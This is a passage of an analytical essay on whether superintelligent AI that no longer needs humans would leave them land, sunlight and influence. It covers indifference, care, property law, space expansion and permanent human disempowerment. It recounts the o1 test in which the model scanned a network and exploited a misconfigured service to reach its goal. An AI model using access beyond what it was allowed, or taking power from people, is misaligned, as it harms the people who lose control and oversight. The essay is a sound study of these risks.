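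AI that no longer needs people might be safer in one respect. Mohseni credits Barnett with the point that it would have less reason to harm them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar case using factory farming. Farm animals suffer because people get meat, milk and eggs from them, whereas a superintelligent AI would have nothing similar to get from people. But an AI that depended on human workers would have a motive to control them.

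But indifference protects a species only where nobody else wants its habitat. Farmers cleared forests because they wanted the land, not because they were hostile to the animals living there, and farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Wild mammals make up only about 4 percent of the total weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Plankton have done better because people do not build on the open ocean, but human emissions have still warmed the water they live in.

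Our prospects therefore depend on how far an AI's needs would overlap with ours, and the number of species people ignore is a poor guide to that. Data centers and factories need land, power, metals and often water, so at least on Earth the overlap would be large.

AI might compete less with people for resources if it operated in space. Haseltine (2026), a founder of several biotechnology companies, argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI already counts as life because it reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and uses energy, and that all life depends on its surroundings, as viruses depend on cells. Huffman (2026), in *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?*, summarizes part of the essay as saying that space may suit AI better than Earth, and he asks why AI would fight over Earth when space has abundant energy and material. Haseltine himself writes that the possible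 outcomes "range from extinction to partnership".

Elon Musk has also suggested that humanity might succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a larger one. The comparison is not very reassuring about what happens to people afterward, since a computer does not use its bootloader again until it restarts.

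Most of AI's growth may well eventually happen in space, but AI would need mines, factories and launch sites on Earth before it could build much anywhere else. An AI trying to grow quickly might use Earth's resources most heavily during those years. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* estimates that building enough in space to capture most of the Sun's energy would take at least centuries. People could therefore share Earth with an independent AI for a long time before most of its growth moved to space.

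### The price of a little sunlight

An AI that had spread through the solar system could still affect Earth by collecting sunlight before it arrives. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Some optimists say it would leave a gap for Earth because it would give up so little sunlight by doing so.

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to let that light reach Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth does not give him a reason to pay. Yudkowsky argues that if Arnault did spend $77 on something, it would be almost entirely because he wanted it.

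The comparison assumes that AI would use all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems, because a lazy AI would earn them less. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to work for it. As an early sign, he points to a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The target had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a badly configured service on the computer running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems can make AI persistent, but much weaker evidence that AI will want unlimited resources, since o1 was working toward a goal people had set and stopped when it reached it.

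*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues more hopefully that even slight concern for people could lead AI systems to preserve them, because doing so would take few resources. Most people would want to save a civilization of intelligent octopuses if they could do so easily and safely. AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up at least that much concern for people. An AI that spent one part in 2 billion of its income on people could let Earth keep its sunlight.

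Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system would not matter even then. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food takes far more, because crops turn very little sunlight into food. Still, an AI that cared about people could provide for them without using the rest of the solar system. He is right that a large economy would not give an AI a reason to care. But it would let an AI provide for people with a smaller share of its resources, so an AI that cared only a little would be more likely to do it.

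Supporting people would take a larger share of an AI economy's energy when AI had just stopped needing them than it would later. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If an independent AI economy used the same amount, taking people's supply would double its own. Once its energy use had doubled ten times, taking that supply would add only a tenth of a percent. If AI cared only slightly about people, that might not be enough to get them through the early years.

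An AI that cared only slightly about people might also keep them in whatever way used the fewest resources. The discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that AI might scan everyone into computers, or let humanity die and later rebuild it from genetic data and internet archives. Someone might call that preserving humanity, though it arguably would not preserve the people who had died.

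### Who could end each arrangement

People who relied on any of these arrangements could not defend it by refusing to work, because AI would not need their work. The choice of arrangement would affect how much say they had and how well they could cope with competition among AI systems.

| What protects people | Who could end it | What people could refuse | Effect of competition among AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
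| Ownership under a shared law | Whoever enforces the law | Offers for their property | Gives AIs a reason to want courts, but dilutes people's share |
| Care | Anyone able to retrain the AI, perhaps including the AI | Whatever the AI thinks they should be free to refuse | Favors AIs that care less, unless something penalizes them |
| Indifference | Any AI that finds a use for what people have | Almost anything, until then | Makes it likelier that some AI finds a use |
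| Low cost and slight care | The AI | Perhaps not even the form in which they survive | Matters little once the cost is tiny |

Competition could strengthen the law, unlike most of the other protections. Many AI systems of similar strength would benefit from a way to settle disputes without fighting, though a single AI stronger than all the others combined would not need one. But competition between countries could weaken the law. If one country let AI companies take farmland and its economy grew faster as a result, others would be under pressure to do the same.

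Care for people becomes easier to sustain as it takes a smaller share of AI systems' resources. Under Mohseni's condition, preventing the spread of misaligned AI requires the average penalty on systems that leave people nothing to match the share that caring systems give up. If caring systems gave up only Earth's sunlight, it would be enough for monitors to catch one offender in a million and take 1 percent of its resources. Keeping alignment stable could therefore be hardest when AI first becomes independent and much easier later.

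The arrangements could also support one another. Secure property rights might protect people while supporting them still took a lot of resources, if the systems enforcing those rights cared about people at least a little. Indifference adds the least, because it ends whenever an AI finds a use for something people have.

### Comfort without influence

If one of these arrangements worked, people would be healthy, safe and richer than anyone today, but AI systems would make nearly all the decisions that shaped the future. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which almost everyone lives in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrinks toward zero.

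Many people might accept having little power in an AI economy. Most of us already have little influence over the world, and we can still have good lives. One voter among 100 million rarely decides anything, and citizens of small countries live with decisions that larger countries make. An 80-year-old with a disease that only AI could cure might reasonably care more about the cure than about who controls the economy. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed that people will probably lose power but argued that this need not be bad if it happened peacefully. The commenter suggested that our discomfort comes partly from loyalty to our own species.

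*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would lose far more, giving up nearly all of the about 4 billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could reach. Individuals could never get enough matter and energy to become as capable as the strongest AI systems. Human civilization would also run out of resources sooner, though still in the very distant future. The essay concludes that even waiting 1,000 years to build such AI would be worthwhile if people could keep a larger share. This will not persuade someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because most of those people would die during the wait.

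A more ordinary objection is that people without influence cannot correct mistakes. Suppose AI provided endless entertainment and people slowly became unhappy in a way it did not detect. Voters today can act together to remove a government over a bad policy, but people who depended entirely on AI could only complain and hope that it responded. Their position would be similar to that of a well-kept dog, which may be comfortable and loved but has an owner who decides whether it can breed.

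People could control much of their own lives without controlling the galaxies. They might run their own towns and schools, decide on their own medical treatment and keep enough land and energy to live without AI's help, while AI acted freely elsewhere. This would take only a small share of AI's resources once its economy was large, and it would let people repair many of the mistakes that affected them most. Giving up distant galaxies seems a much smaller loss than giving up the ability to refuse a treatment or change how one's town is run.
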